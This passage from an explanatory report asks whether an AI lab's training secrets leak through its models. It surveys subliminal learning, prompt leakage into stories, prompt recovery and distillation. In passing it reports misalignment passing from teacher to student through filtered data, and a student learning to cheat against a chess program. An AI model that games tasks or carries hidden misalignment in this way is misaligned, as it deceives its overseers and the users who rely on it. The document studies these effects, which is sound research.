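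In these experiments, however, the models usually wrote text related to the secret, such as hints about a hidden word. The auditing program was also set up to look for a known kind of secret. The equivalent for the learning-rate rule would be recovering the formula from configuration files, which is much easier than recovering it from meeting summaries.

In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) came closer to testing unrelated text. They put a secret word in a model's prompt, told the model not to mention or hint at it, and asked for a short story on any subject. A second copy of the model then read two stories written with different secret words and had to pick the one that matched a given word. Guessing would be right half the time.

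The secret word never appeared in the stories, but the reader was right 64% to 79% of the time for five of the seven models. When the secret was "lighthouse", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about an old man polishing a great lens at the top of a spiral staircase. With up to 20 guesses and no list of candidates, the reader named Opus's exact word in 14 of 30 trials.

Models told to avoid anything associated with the word usually avoided it so strongly that the reader chose the wrong story. GPT-5.4's reader was right only 8.8% of the time, so someone who knew to reverse its choices would have been right 91.2% of the time.

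The amount of leakage depended on how much freedom the task gave the model. Short jokes showed no leakage, because the models told much the same jokes whatever the secret was. Five-paragraph essays showed leakage in only one of the five models tested. Stories by two Llama models with 3 and 8 billion weights showed no leakage, but stories by one with 70 billion did.

Holtzman and West tested secrets in the prompt, and they suspect that these leak because the secret is active while the model writes. A rule stored in the weights may not be active when the model summarises a meeting, so their result applies more to retrieval than to knowledge in the weights. If an engineer's prompt contains the rule, other text that the model writes in the same session may carry signs of it. This supports Wutschitz and colleagues' policy that an output inherits the restrictions of every document used to produce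 it.

The evidence is therefore strongest that narrow training changes activations, and good but less consistent that it changes unrelated outputs. None of these experiments trained a technical insight into a model's weights and then had a reader recover it from writing on another subject. A formula would probably be harder to recover than a word like "lighthouse", because it consists of exact numbers and provides little imagery for a story. But a student model trained on large amounts of such text may pick up traits that no person would notice in it.

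## What passes from a teacher model to a student through unrelated data?

AI developers often train one model on text that another has written. If a laboratory's research model has learned the learning-rate rule, an obvious precaution is to delete everything about training runs from its outputs before training another model on them. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed in *Subliminal Learning* that this filtering can fail. In their experiments, a student model acquired a trait of its teacher from data with no apparent connection to the trait, an effect they call subliminal learning.

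### Owls and numbers

The main experiment has five steps:

1. The researchers take a base model and give one copy a trait, for example by telling it in the prompt that it loves owls. Fine-tuning also works. This copy is the teacher.
2. The teacher writes data in a narrow field. It continues lists of numbers, writes code, or reasons through mathematics problems.
3. A filter discards any output that refers to the trait. For number lists, it keeps only outputs in a strict format.
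4. The researchers fine-tune another copy of the same base model on the remaining outputs, without the instruction about owls. This copy is the student.
5. They ask the student questions such as what its favourite animal is.

*Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the work in April 2026. According to Nature Asia's press release, *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students trained on numbers from GPT-4.1 mentioned the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students of a teacher with no favourite.

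Misalignment passed in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. In another test, a teacher fine-tuned on insecure code wrote out its reasoning on mathematics problems. The researchers kept only correct answers with harmless reasoning, yet the student became misaligned, while students of well-behaved teachers did not. Cloud and colleagues read examples themselves to look for hidden references the filter might have missed, and found none. Language models asked to spot the trait in the data could not do so reliably.

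Other teams have repeated the owl experiment with open models. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen2.5-7B and a preference for cats. The original model named cats as its favourite animal in 3.1% of answers, a student of an unbiased teacher in 2.9%, and a student of the cat-loving teacher in 91.1%. That last rate fell to 34.3% when the teacher answered medical questions instead of continuing numbers. A laboratory's ordinary text, such as meeting summaries, is more like the medical answers than like lists of random numbers.

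A favourite animal is a very simple trait, yet it is unclear what the student learns. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that if every teacher likes the animal, the experiment cannot distinguish a student that has acquired the preference from one that only tends to mention the animal. If the teacher's trait were knowledge of a secret, a tendency to mention the secret would still be a leak.

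### Why shared starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains how unrelated data can have this effect. Suppose teacher and student start with the same weights, and training then shifts the teacher's weights by a small amount. If the student then takes one small training step towards copying the teacher's output on any input, the theorem guarantees that this step does not move the student away from the teacher.

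A simplified version of the argument uses *J*, the list of slopes of the output with respect to each weight. For a small shift, the teacher's output differs from the student's by *J*Δ. To reduce that difference, the student's weights shift by

*δ* = *η* *J*ᵀ*J*Δ

where *η* is the learning rate. Multiplying the two shifts together, weight by weight, and adding up the results gives

Δ · *δ* = *η* ‖*J*Δ‖² ≥ 0

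A square cannot be negative, so the student's shift never points away from the teacher's. If the teacher's shift came from a training step on some task with error *L*, then Δ = −*η*ₜ∇*L*, where *η*ₜ is the teacher's learning rate. To a first approximation, the student's step changes the error on that task by

∇*L* · *δ* = −(*η*/*η*ₜ) ‖*J*Δ‖² ≤ 0

The student therefore gets better at the teacher's task, or at least no worse, although its training data was unrelated to the task.

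In an example with two weights, training shifts the teacher's weights by (0.2, 0.1). An unrelated input has slopes (1, −1), so the teacher's output on that input rises by 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. With *η* = 0.5, the student's weights shift by 0.5 × 0.1 × (1, −1) = (0.05, −0.05). The student's second weight moves in the opposite direction from the teacher's, but the overlap with the teacher's shift is still positive, at 0.05 × 0.2 − 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. For an input with slopes (1, −2), the teacher's output does not change, so the student learns nothing from it.

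The argument fails if the two models start from different random weights. The difference between their outputs then comes mostly from their different starting points, and the same weight may have a different function in each network. A correction to the student's output therefore need not reflect what the teacher learned.

Even with shared weights, the guarantee can hold when nothing transfers. It also covers only one small training step, while real training takes thousands.

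### Learning digits from noise

Among the early experiments, the one on handwritten digits matters most to a laboratory with secrets, because it passed on an ability instead of a preference. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated it 100 times to see what happens after the first training step. Their small network had 13 outputs, ten for the digits and three spare ones that mean nothing.

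The researchers made two copies of the network, a teacher and a student, with the same random weights. They trained the teacher on 50,000 labelled pictures of digits, correcting only its ten digit outputs. Its three spare outputs changed too, because they depend on the same hidden layers. The researchers then showed both networks 60,000 pictures of random noise and trained the student to match the teacher's spare outputs. Finally, they tested the student's digit outputs on real digits.

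Although the student had never trained on digit pictures, labels or digit outputs, it classified 55.28% of the test pictures correctly on average, with individual runs between 26% and 76%. Guessing would give about 10%.

In 78% of the training steps, the student's update pointed slightly toward better digit recognition. The match averaged only 0.0075, on a scale where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction, but this small bias built up over many steps into a real ability. When Kitkana and Arora removed the matching part from each update, accuracy fell to 10.14%, although the student copied the spare outputs just as well.

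Li and colleagues tested the role of the starting weights with a similar network. The student scored 75.16% when it started from the same weights as the teacher and 9.52% when it started from different ones. It learned nothing about digits when they froze its hidden layers and adjusted only the weights of the spare outputs. The ability therefore passes through the hidden layers, which both kinds of output share.

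These networks are tiny, and the student copied exact numerical outputs. A language model's text reveals much less about the model, because each word is only one sample from the many it might have written.

### Can language models pass on a skill?

*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested more complex traits in language models with 9 to 35 billion weights. For one trait, the researchers generated a small neural network at random and trained a teacher to predict its outputs. The network turns four numbers into four others by an arbitrary rule that no document has described, and the teacher needed 50,000 examples to learn it well. The teacher then extended lists of words and answered everyday requests. The researchers deleted any response that contained a digit or a word from the original task, and trained a student on the rest.

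The table gives the strongest result for each trait.

| Trait | What the student trained on | Teacher | Student | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the random network (share of variation explained) | Word lists and everyday answers | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.27 for the best straight-line formula |
| Counting letters in a list of words | Everyday answers | 95.2% | 59.8% | 27.3% for the original model |
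| Answering in French if the prompt contains a woman's name | Number lists | 95.5% | 23.5% | 0% for prompts with a man's name or none |
| Cheating against a chess program | Number lists | nearly always | 58.3% | 10.9% for the original model |

The random network resembles the learning-rate rule more closely than a preference for owls does, since both turn numbers into other numbers in a way nobody could guess. The student learned some of this mapping, but not well enough to be of much use. Its average error was 3.73, compared with 1.05 for the teacher and 5.46 for always giving the average answer. Two other random networks gave weaker results.

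The outcome also depended on what the student was trained on. In the successful run, it learned from the probabilities of the teacher's 32 most likely next tokens at each position. A student that learned from the text alone explained none of the variation. It did learn the format, always answering with four numbers, which the original model had done in only 3 of 3,000 attempts. The rule about French did pass through text alone, but this took 4.5 million number lists instead of 90,000, and the rate never exceeded 17%. Letter counting passed through text alone with only 11,000 answers, probably because the student already had some of the skill.

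A laboratory's later models are more exposed to this transfer than an outsider's, because the laboratory has its own models' probabilities, while an outsider who collects answers from a public service usually has only the text.

Dubiński and colleagues call their results an existence proof and do not claim to know when such transfer happens in practice. Their strongest skill results also required training only the parts of the network that bring in information from earlier words, an unusual setup.

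No published experiment appears to have tested whether a particular fact or a research method can pass between language models through unrelated data. The nearest evidence on facts is a study by Behrens and Zdeborová. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) reports that a teacher in that study memorised random data, and its output probabilities on some of the data gave a student knowledge of the rest. A student might therefore learn one of the laboratory's facts from a teacher's answers about others, but memorising random data is very different from understanding a technical method.

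### What the student picks up

A student model can learn to prefer owls from a teacher's lists of numbers. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trace this effect to a steering vector, a fixed pattern of values that changes a model's behaviour when added to its activations. They calculated the teacher's vector by averaging the difference between its activations with and without the instruction to love an animal, and the student's vector from its activations before and after training. The two vectors grew more alike as the student trained.

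The researchers also removed the vector from the teacher's activations while the teacher wrote numbers. Students then acquired almost none of the preference, even though the teacher's prompt still contained the instruction. When the researchers undid the change along the student's vector, more than half of the preference disappeared.

In their explanation, a steering vector has several effects at once. It makes the model mention owls when someone asks about animals and slightly changes which numbers the model writes. The changes to the numbers have no meaning and depend on the particular model. A filter removes mentions of owls but leaves the altered numbers, and the easiest way for the student to imitate those numbers is to learn the same vector. The vector then also affects the student's answers about animals.

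This would explain why some traits do not pass to the student. Adding the vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs did not make the original model prefer those animals, and students did not acquire those preferences either. It would also explain why transfer between unrelated models is weak, because another model's numbers respond differently.

But a single vector may be too simple to carry a skill. Dubiński and colleagues trained one directly on examples from the random network, and it did as well as their student on ordinary test inputs. When they added 0.5 to every input, the share of variation explained fell to 0.11 with the vector and 0.29 for the student, so the student had learned something more general. For the learning-rate rule, a vector might make a model choose lower learning rates overall, but applying the formula at every model size would probably require more than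 a single vector.

Blank and colleagues also found that, in the three models they tested, a preference passed only when they trained LoRA adapters, not when they updated all the weights. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) adds that the effect weakens or disappears if the standing instruction at the start of the prompt differs between training and testing. The effect therefore seems fragile, but a laboratory could also miss it by testing a student with a different instruction from the one used in training.

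### Related traits and recoverable prompts

A tester who looks only for the teacher's exact trait can miss what has passed. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers 30 different favourite colours, cities or animals and measured how each student's probability of giving every possible answer changed:

SL(*z*, *z*′) = average over questions of log(probability of *z*′ after training ÷ probability before)

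where *z* is the teacher's trait and *z*′ is the student's answer. In 75.3% of 900 tests, some other answer gained more than the teacher's own trait. That still leaves the teacher's trait in first place 24.7% of the time, compared with 3.3% if the 30 answers were in random order. The other answers that gained were often similar to the trait. After training on numbers from a teacher that loved vermilion, a student's typical probability of naming red was more than 50,000 times that of a control student, while its probability of naming vermilion was only about 1.2 times as high.

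This is partly reassuring for the laboratory. If numbers behave like colours, a student might acquire a preference for slowly falling learning rates without acquiring the formula. But nobody has tested this, and even knowing which general approach the laboratory favoured would narrow an outsider's search.

Hu and colleagues show that the data can give away a trait even when the student learns nothing. They start from the fact that the prompt that produced a set of answers also predicts those answers best. If *s*\* is the teacher's prompt and *s* is any other candidate, the expected error is

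error(*s*) = constant + KL(answers with *s*\* ‖ answers with *s*)

The last term measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. It is zero when *s* is the original prompt and, under mild conditions, positive for every other prompt. Anyone with enough data and the model that generated it could in principle search for the prompt with the lowest error.

The SALVE method first finds a list of numbers that works well in place of a prompt. It then has the model put these numbers into words and keeps the sentences that best predict the data. Given 10,000 number lists as data, it recovered a prompt that named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. It also succeeded with data from two Llama models whose students had acquired hardly any preference. A laboratory therefore can't conclude that a data set is clean just because a student trained on it seems unaffected.

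This matters most when an engineer puts the learning-rate rule in the prompt and the model writes about something else, as in Holtzman and West's experiment with secret words and short stories. To recover the prompt, someone would need a great many such outputs and the weights of the model that wrote them. SALVE recovered the teacher's general instruction but not its exact wording, so it might reveal that the prompt was about learning rates but miss the formula. It was much less reliable when the researchers changed the teacher's activations instead of its prompt, which is closer to storing a rule in the weights.

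### Who shares the starting weights?

Cloud and colleagues found that numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano affected students based on the same model but not students based on Qwen2.5. Numbers from GPT-4.1 did affect students based on GPT-4o, and vice versa, probably because OpenAI had trained both models from the same earlier version. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, the version published in *Nature*, therefore says that the base models must be the same or "behaviourally matched".

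Dubiński and colleagues found the same limit for a skill. They trained Nemotron on answers from the Qwen teacher that had learned to count letters. Nemotron then scored 9.5% at counting letters, against 9.3% for a control, although it reached 80.9% when they directly taught it the skill.

Later work suggests that shared weights strengthen the effect but are not always necessary. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) compares a Qwen student and a Llama student trained on the same million number lists from a Qwen teacher that favored cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers. The Llama student named them in only a few percent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training. The paper also cites work in which traits passed between model families more easily through ordinary language than through numbers.

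*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) varied the models' starting weights, training text, size and design, and found statistically significant transfer in every case. In one form of training, transfer was not consistently stronger when the teacher and student were the same model. Some published models that were supposed to have been trained from different random weights had not been, so the researchers trained new ones for the comparison.

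One possible reason for the disagreement is that some effects of Blank and colleagues' vectors are common to many models. A large enough data set might pass those effects on to any student, while the stronger, model-specific effects would reach only students related to the teacher. A statistically significant rise in the probability of an animal's name is also a much weaker result than a working skill.

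Two models share a starting point when a laboratory develops one from the other, or when it fine-tunes one copy of its research model on a compartment's files and another for general use. If the first copy writes training data for the second, some of what it learned from the files may reach the second even if the laboratory filters the data. An outsider's model usually has different starting weights, so an outsider would learn much more from ordinary answers on the subject than from hidden signals in unrelated ones. The exception is when a laboratory builds its research model on an open model, because anyone can download the same starting weights.

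### Does a fresh student break the channel?

Lee and colleagues found that most of an unwanted ability does not transfer to a new, randomly initialised network trained on an unlearned model's outputs. This seems to conflict with subliminal learning, in which a student acquires abilities that its training data does not show.

The starting weights explain most of the apparent conflict. Lee and colleagues' new networks started with weights unrelated to their teachers', and Li and colleagues' digit students learned nothing under the same condition. Lee and colleagues' networks were also slow to relearn the removed subject, so little of it can have passed to them. Given the results of *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, a fresh student may still pick up a faint trace, which would matter more for a one-line secret than for a whole language such as Korean.

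Hidden knowledge can also survive without any transfer, as it did in Lee and colleagues' model that already knew Korean. This makes UNDO, their method that uses less compute, harder to judge, because its student is a damaged copy of the teacher. The unwanted ability could survive in the damaged weights, or it could return during the repair, since training on the teacher's outputs may move the student back towards weights in which the ability is only suppressed. The theorem doesn't settle this, because it applies to small differences between the two models. Both explanations fit the finding that relearning is slower after more damage.

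A laboratory could separate the two explanations by repairing two identical damaged copies, one on the suppressed model's outputs and the other on a filtered model's outputs. If the first copy relearned the ability faster, the suppressed model's outputs would be part of the problem. Random noise alone does not reliably block transfer. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that adding noise to the weights of both teacher and student made transfer 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in a Llama model. UNDO adds noise only to the student, which may work quite differently.

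The laboratory could instead let the transfer happen and then try to remove what was transferred. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) train on several data sets from the same teacher and look for a direction in which the weights always move. Because the data sets cover different subjects, this shared direction should correspond to the hidden trait. They could remove it without knowing the trait in advance, and doing so removed the students' animal preferences with almost no damage to other tasks. However, a research model's general skill at configuring training runs might also correspond to a shared direction, and the method would then remove that skill along with the rule.

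## Can research competence be separated from the secrets that trained it?

A laboratory that removes the learning-rate rule, or keeps it out of the training data, assumes that it will still have a good research model afterwards. A more pessimistic view is that the model's skill consists largely of the laboratory's secrets, so nobody can have one without the other. The argument for this view has four premises:

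1. The model is good at research because the laboratory trained it on its secrets.
2. Training mixes the skill and the secrets in the same weights, so nobody can take out the secrets and leave the skill.
3. The model uses the same weights for every task, so all its skilled work draws on the secrets.
4. Anyone who receives work that draws on a secret can learn the secret from it.

Conclusion: the laboratory cannot let people outside a compartment use the model's skill without giving them the secrets.

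No published source appears to state the whole argument, but parts of it are familiar. Premise 2 extends Bogen and colleagues' point that nobody can cleanly identify the part of the weights that came from one document. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues remark that access to weights can reveal some of the methods used to produce them. Premise 4 goes well beyond that, because most people receive a model's work and never see its weights.

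Emily Harding, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, holds a milder version of the conclusion. According to The News International's *Can AI protect classified data?*, she sees a catch-22 for US defence agencies, since an AI tool with too much sensitive data is a security risk and one with too little works badly. This is a trade-off in which an agency gives up some usefulness for some secrecy, whereas the inseparability argument implies that no such trade-off is possible.

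Whether the premises hold depends on what "the secrets" are. A secret may be text in the model's training data, a habit of judgement the model acquired, or the recipe the laboratory used to build it.

### A secret the model has read

If the secret is a memo that states the learning-rate rule, premise 1 is hard to believe. One line about learning rates cannot explain a research model's ability to find bugs, plan experiments and interpret charts. A model trained without the memo would lose the formula and keep nearly everything else. The laboratory could then retrieve the memo for people with access. Brian Raymond, who runs the data company Unstructured, recommends this approach for defence agencies, and The News International reports his claim that it lets analysts fetch only the data their jobs permit.

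The premise is more plausible for a whole archive. Suppose the laboratory has 10,000 internal documents, and leaving out any one of them lowers the model's score on research tasks by 0.001 points, too little for anyone to notice. If the losses simply add up, leaving out all of them lowers the score by 10 points.

This matters because a need-to-know rule closes most compartments to most people. If the laboratory divides the archive into 20 equal compartments, each worth half a point, an engineer with access to only one gets a model that scores 9.5 points below the full one. The laboratory could therefore separate any one secret from the model's skill with little loss, but might find the loss from separating all of them unacceptable. The real losses may not simply add up, since documents repeat one another and some are useful only in combination.

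### A secret that has become a habit

Good researchers also know things that nobody has written down. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge and said that we can know more than we can tell. In the 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser. He found that none succeeded from written sources alone, and that those that did succeed had been in contact with people who already had a working laser.

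MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, applied the idea to bomb design, using historical records and designers' recollections. They retold part of the story in *The Independent*. Before the Los Alamos laboratory opened, the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join because designing an atomic bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos eventually needed several thousand staff, many of whom worked on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

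MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that if nuclear weapons design stopped, and no new generation learned from the old one, the weapons would be uninvented in an important but qualified sense. Building them again would be closer to reinventing them than to copying them.

A research model could acquire comparable habits from a year of rewarded training runs. It might learn which odd results to ignore, when to abandon a run, or how far to trust an experiment on a small model. There would be no document to filter out, so premise 2 is strongest here, especially if research habits share neurons, as Michaud and colleagues' artificial skills often did.

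But tacit knowledge also counts against premise 4. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes Spinardi and MacKenzie's definition of tacit knowledge as knowledge that nobody has formulated, and perhaps nobody can, and so is hard to convey through documents and files. An engineer who reads that the model stopped a run after 4,000 steps learns about one decision but does not acquire the judgement behind it, just as Collins's scientists could not build a laser from reading about a working one.

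Know-how is harder for the laboratory to protect in a model than in a weapons designer. A model's habits are in its weights, so a thief who copies the weights file gets the habits too, without an apprenticeship or anyone having to put them into words. The know-how would also last as long as the weights are stored, whereas MacKenzie and Spinardi describe designers' know-how fading as they retire. Even without the weights, a user can ask the model what it would do in thousands of invented situations, more than any human expert would have the patience to answer.

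A thief would still need more than know-how. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists some of what a country needs for a nuclear weapon, including fissile material, processing plants, money and institutions that can manage a large construction project. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a stolen training recipe is little use to someone without enough computing power, data and engineering talent. Unlike a stolen document, though, a stolen research model might supply some of that talent.

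Some habits may turn out to be facts that nobody has yet written down. For example, if a model has learned from rewards how to pick learning rates, its choices may look like intuition, but an engineer could plot them against model size and find that a one-line formula predicts nearly all of them. Tacit knowledge, as defined, includes both what people have not formulated and what they cannot formulate, and only the second kind makes premise 4 permanently false.

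### A secret recipe the model never learned

Suppose the laboratory used the rule to build the research model but never showed it the rule. Premise 1 is still true in a sense, because the rule helped produce the model's skill. But the model can have that skill without its weights containing a usable description of the rule. Similarly, a child whose teacher uses an unpublished method can learn to read without finding out what the method was.

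The model's skill may not even require the learning-rate rule. The rule saves a tenth of the compute, so a laboratory without it could train an equally good model with a ninth more compute. That would not be true of every insight. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of training on human ratings, which would have greatly improved any language model a thief could train, had the thief obtained the technique before its publication. More compute alone might not have been a practical substitute.

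The recipe can still leak through the weights. Some of it is easy to see, since the number and sizes of the tables of weights reveal much of the network's design. A learning rate is harder to recover. With the simple training step used so far, a finished weight is

*w*(final) = *w*(start) − (*η*₁*g*₁ + *η*₂*g*₂ + … + *η*ₜ*g*ₜ)

where *t* is the number of steps. Someone who knows only *w*(final) cannot tell whether training took large steps along gentle slopes or small steps along steep ones. Many schedules would fit.

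The position changes if a thief also gets two copies of the model, saved immediately before and after one step, and the text used in that step. The thief can then calculate the slope and solve for the learning rate:

*η* = (*w*(old) − *w*(new)) / *g*

If a weight fell from 0.5000 to 0.4994 and the slope was 3, the learning rate was 0.0006 / 3 = 0.0002. In practice, the calculation would be much harder because engineers save copies much further apart and use more complicated updates. Even so, a laboratory that wants to hide its recipe should guard the copies saved during training as carefully as the finished model.

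AI systems may make weights easier to interpret. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, describes *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, a paper by Rikiya Takehi and colleagues. The paper reports that leading language models, in particular OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can interpret and modify a machine learning model's raw weights when given them as text. Willison found that a much smaller open model could handle one of the paper's examples. However, working out what a network does is different from working out how it was trained, and a large language model has far too many weights to fit in a prompt.

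Outsiders without the weights have less evidence. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say outsiders may be able to infer part of a new model's design from its test results, its outputs and how long it takes to respond. None of these would normally show the learning rates used in training.

### What competitors copy through distillation

Competitors have already tried to copy laboratories' models on a large scale, and these attempts help show whether a model's skills can be copied without the secrets used to train it. *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* (Tishler, 2026) describes several accusations from this year. Anthropic said that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. The campaigns concentrated on reasoning, coding and Claude's ability to carry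 out tasks by itself. OpenAI told a US House committee in February that DeepSeek employees had evaded its access restrictions to collect answers for training.

These accounts come from the accusers. Stronger evidence comes from Elon Musk, the head of xAI, who admitted under cross-examination that his company had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models.

A student model trained on Claude's answers may learn to write good code, but training it does not reveal to its developers which learning rates Anthropic used, how it cleaned its data or how it designed its rewards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make a similar distinction between stolen weights, which give a thief one working model, and stolen insights, which help the thief build many. A distilled copy is closer to stolen weights, because the competitor has to distil again when the original laboratory releases a better model. A competitor who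 understood the method could apply it to its own next model.

Even if DeepSeek copied another company's abilities, it still needed methods of its own, which the low costs reported for copying can obscure. Tishler cites about $6 million in marginal training compute for DeepSeek's R1, which OpenAI alleges was partly a product of distillation, and more than $2 billion for developing a version of ChatGPT. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that DeepSeek's own figure of $5.6 million, for the related model V3, covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments. Analysts have put the company's hardware spending at well over $500 million. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute DeepSeek's success at least partly to algorithmic innovations, including distillation from reasoning models.

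So a competitor can copy a model's skill without learning the recipe used to train it. This contradicts the inseparability argument when the secret is the recipe, but it is less reassuring for the laboratory when the secret is content or habits. Distilling a coding assistant copies its ability to write code, but not the laboratory's secret method of training it. If a research model configures training runs, however, the copied skill includes choosing learning rates, and how to choose them is itself the secret. A student model that imitates enough of those choices has learned the rule in practice, even if its developers have never seen the formula.

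### How much of the skill needs the secrets?

One objection to premise 1 is that a research model learns most of what it knows from public material, such as textbooks, published papers, open-source programs and discussions of failed experiments. A model needs no access to a compartment for anything it can learn from public sources.

This is right about most of the skill, but the laboratory's competitors can train on public material too, so the laboratory cares about its margin over them. If its research model solves 70 tasks out of 100, and a model trained only on public data solves 60, the question of whether skill can be separated from secrets applies only to the 10 additional tasks. Those may be the most valuable, because nobody else's model can do them. The margin also shrinks as other researchers publish the same discoveries.

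Even the extra skill a model gains from a laboratory's internal files may not consist of secrets. These files contain much ordinary practice, such as an engineer tracking down a bug or a reviewer rejecting a badly designed experiment. Reading them can make a model a better researcher. The laboratory owns these examples, but they teach general skills, which may be the same ones a competitor's staff would teach.

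One objection to Premise 2 is that, in experiments, models trained on filtered data lost the filtered subject but kept their general ability. But those experiments removed subjects such as virology, which contribute little to tests of general ability. Knowing how to configure a training run is part of AI research skill, so removing that knowledge must reduce the skill somewhat. The experiments support only the weaker conclusion that a filtered model usually loses much less than a model that has to forget the same material later.

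It also helps that the filter can be narrow. It only has to keep the model from knowing more about learning rates than the public does. If the filter removes internal files and leaves every tutorial in place, the model should choose learning rates about as well as a competent outsider. It will not choose them as well as the laboratory's own staff, which is the purpose of the compartment.

### Does using a method disclose it?

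Whether work that draws on a secret discloses it depends largely on what the model hands over, though Premise 4 treats all such work as disclosure. The table shows what an engineer outside the compartment could learn if she asked for a speech recogniser and the model used the rule to train it.

| What she receives | What it reveals about the rule |
|---|---|
| The finished recogniser | Almost nothing, unless she can reconstruct the training from the weights |
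| A report that the run met its target | Nothing about the learning rates |
| The cost of the run | That the laboratory has a cheaper method than the usual ones |
| The configuration file | The learning rates for one model size |
| Files for models of several sizes | Enough to fit the formula |

A laboratory could use this difference by having the research model configure and run the training inside the compartment, then pass on only the recogniser. The engineer would get the full benefit of the model's skill without seeing settings such as the learning rate. But she could not check the configuration or find out why a run had failed, so somebody inside the compartment would have to do that for her.

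This arrangement fails the influence test, because a filtered model would have produced a slightly different recogniser at a higher cost, but the rule remains secret. A laboratory that only wants to keep its methods from outsiders can therefore accept some outputs that fail the influence test. It would need that stricter test if it could not predict what a determined reader might recover from those outputs.

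Telling the model to use the rule without mentioning it would be much weaker protection, because auditors could often uncover secrets that the models in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* denied knowing. Premise 4 is false in general but close to true for configuration files, which are what engineers want from a research model.

### A test with twin models

A laboratory could test the argument directly by training models that differ only in whether they have read its internal notes. It would proceed as follows:

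1. Train model A on public text and the internal notes.
2. Train model B with the same procedure, but replace the notes with an equal amount of public text.
3. Train model C on the notes after changing the formula's constant throughout, for example from 0.0004 to 0.0005.
4. Give each model 400 projects from teams that have nothing to do with the rule, such as a speech recogniser or a weather forecaster. Every project needs a learning rate, and no prompt mentions the rule. Count how often the model's choice comes within 2% of the true formula.
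5. Give each model 400 research tasks that don't involve learning rates, such as finding a bug or designing a fair experiment, and count how many it solves.

These results are invented:

| Model | Internal notes | Projects that follow the true rule | General research tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Genuine | 248 (62%) | 284 (71%) |
| B | None | 36 (9%) | 272 (68%) |
| C | Changed constant | 32 (8%) | 284 (71%) |

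Model A applies the rule 53 percentage points more often than model B. To see how much of this could be chance, the tester calculates the standard error, a measure of how much the difference would vary from one set of projects to another:

standard error = √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*)

The standard error of the difference is about 2.8 points with *p*₁ = 0.62, *p*₂ = 0.09 and *n* = 400. The true difference is probably within two standard errors of the observed 53 points, or between 47 and 59 points, so the notes have clearly affected model A's work for other teams. A leak isn't needed to explain model B's 9%, because public advice sometimes recommends the same values.

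The difference in general skill is 3 points, with a standard error of about 3.3. The true difference could be as large as 9 points or could slightly favour model B. The tester would need about 3,700 tasks per model to have a good chance of detecting a real difference of 3 points.

These results seem to cast doubt on premise 2, since model B has most of the skill and rarely applies the secret rule. Premise 3 still describes model A, which applies the rule in other teams' projects. The laboratory should therefore give those teams model B rather than rely on model A not to use the rule.

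Model C becomes important if model B does badly. Suppose B had solved only 45% of the general tasks. The tasks might require the secrets, or B might have missed the practice that the notes provide. If C still solved 71%, lack of practice would be the better explanation, because C read just as many notes but learned the wrong constant. But C is hard to prepare. The notes also record the results of past runs, and a capable model might notice that the best results do not fit the changed formula, so a convincing version would need new results that do. Changing one constant would also test only one secret out of many.

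The laboratory trains all of these models with the same secret recipe, so comparing them cannot show whether their skill depends on it. To test that, the laboratory would need to train another model with a published learning-rate schedule and a ninth more compute. If that model did as well as the others, their skill would not depend on the recipe.

The same models can also help test premise 4. Origin's *How Much ‘Alpha’ Lives in Your AI Traces?* describes a suitable design for a related question, whether someone could reconstruct a company's private know-how from its ordinary conversations with AI. One model reads the conversations without seeing any code, documents or hints, and a separate step checks each of its claims against internal evidence. A finding counts only if it is a private rule that the company uses repeatedly and that changes what the company does. A laboratory could give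 a reading model unlabelled batches of work from models A and B. If it stated the rule about equally often for both, it would probably be drawing on general knowledge rather than anything the notes had added.

Expense is a serious obstacle. Two training runs can differ by chance, so the laboratory would need several copies of each model, and few laboratories could afford that with full-size models. It could train one model on public text and vary the data only in the last stage of training, but Deeb and Roger's results suggest that facts learned late may be unusually easy to separate. Small models would also be cheaper, but Roland and colleagues found that the effects of separation change with model size.

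### Models trained on internal or classified material

No laboratory appears to have published a comparison of this kind, although companies do train models on internal material. In 2023, Nvidia engineers described ChipNeMo, a group of open Llama 2 models that they had trained further on the company's chip-design documents and code. Their aim was to make the models more useful to chip designers, not to find out whether Nvidia's methods would appear in unrelated work.

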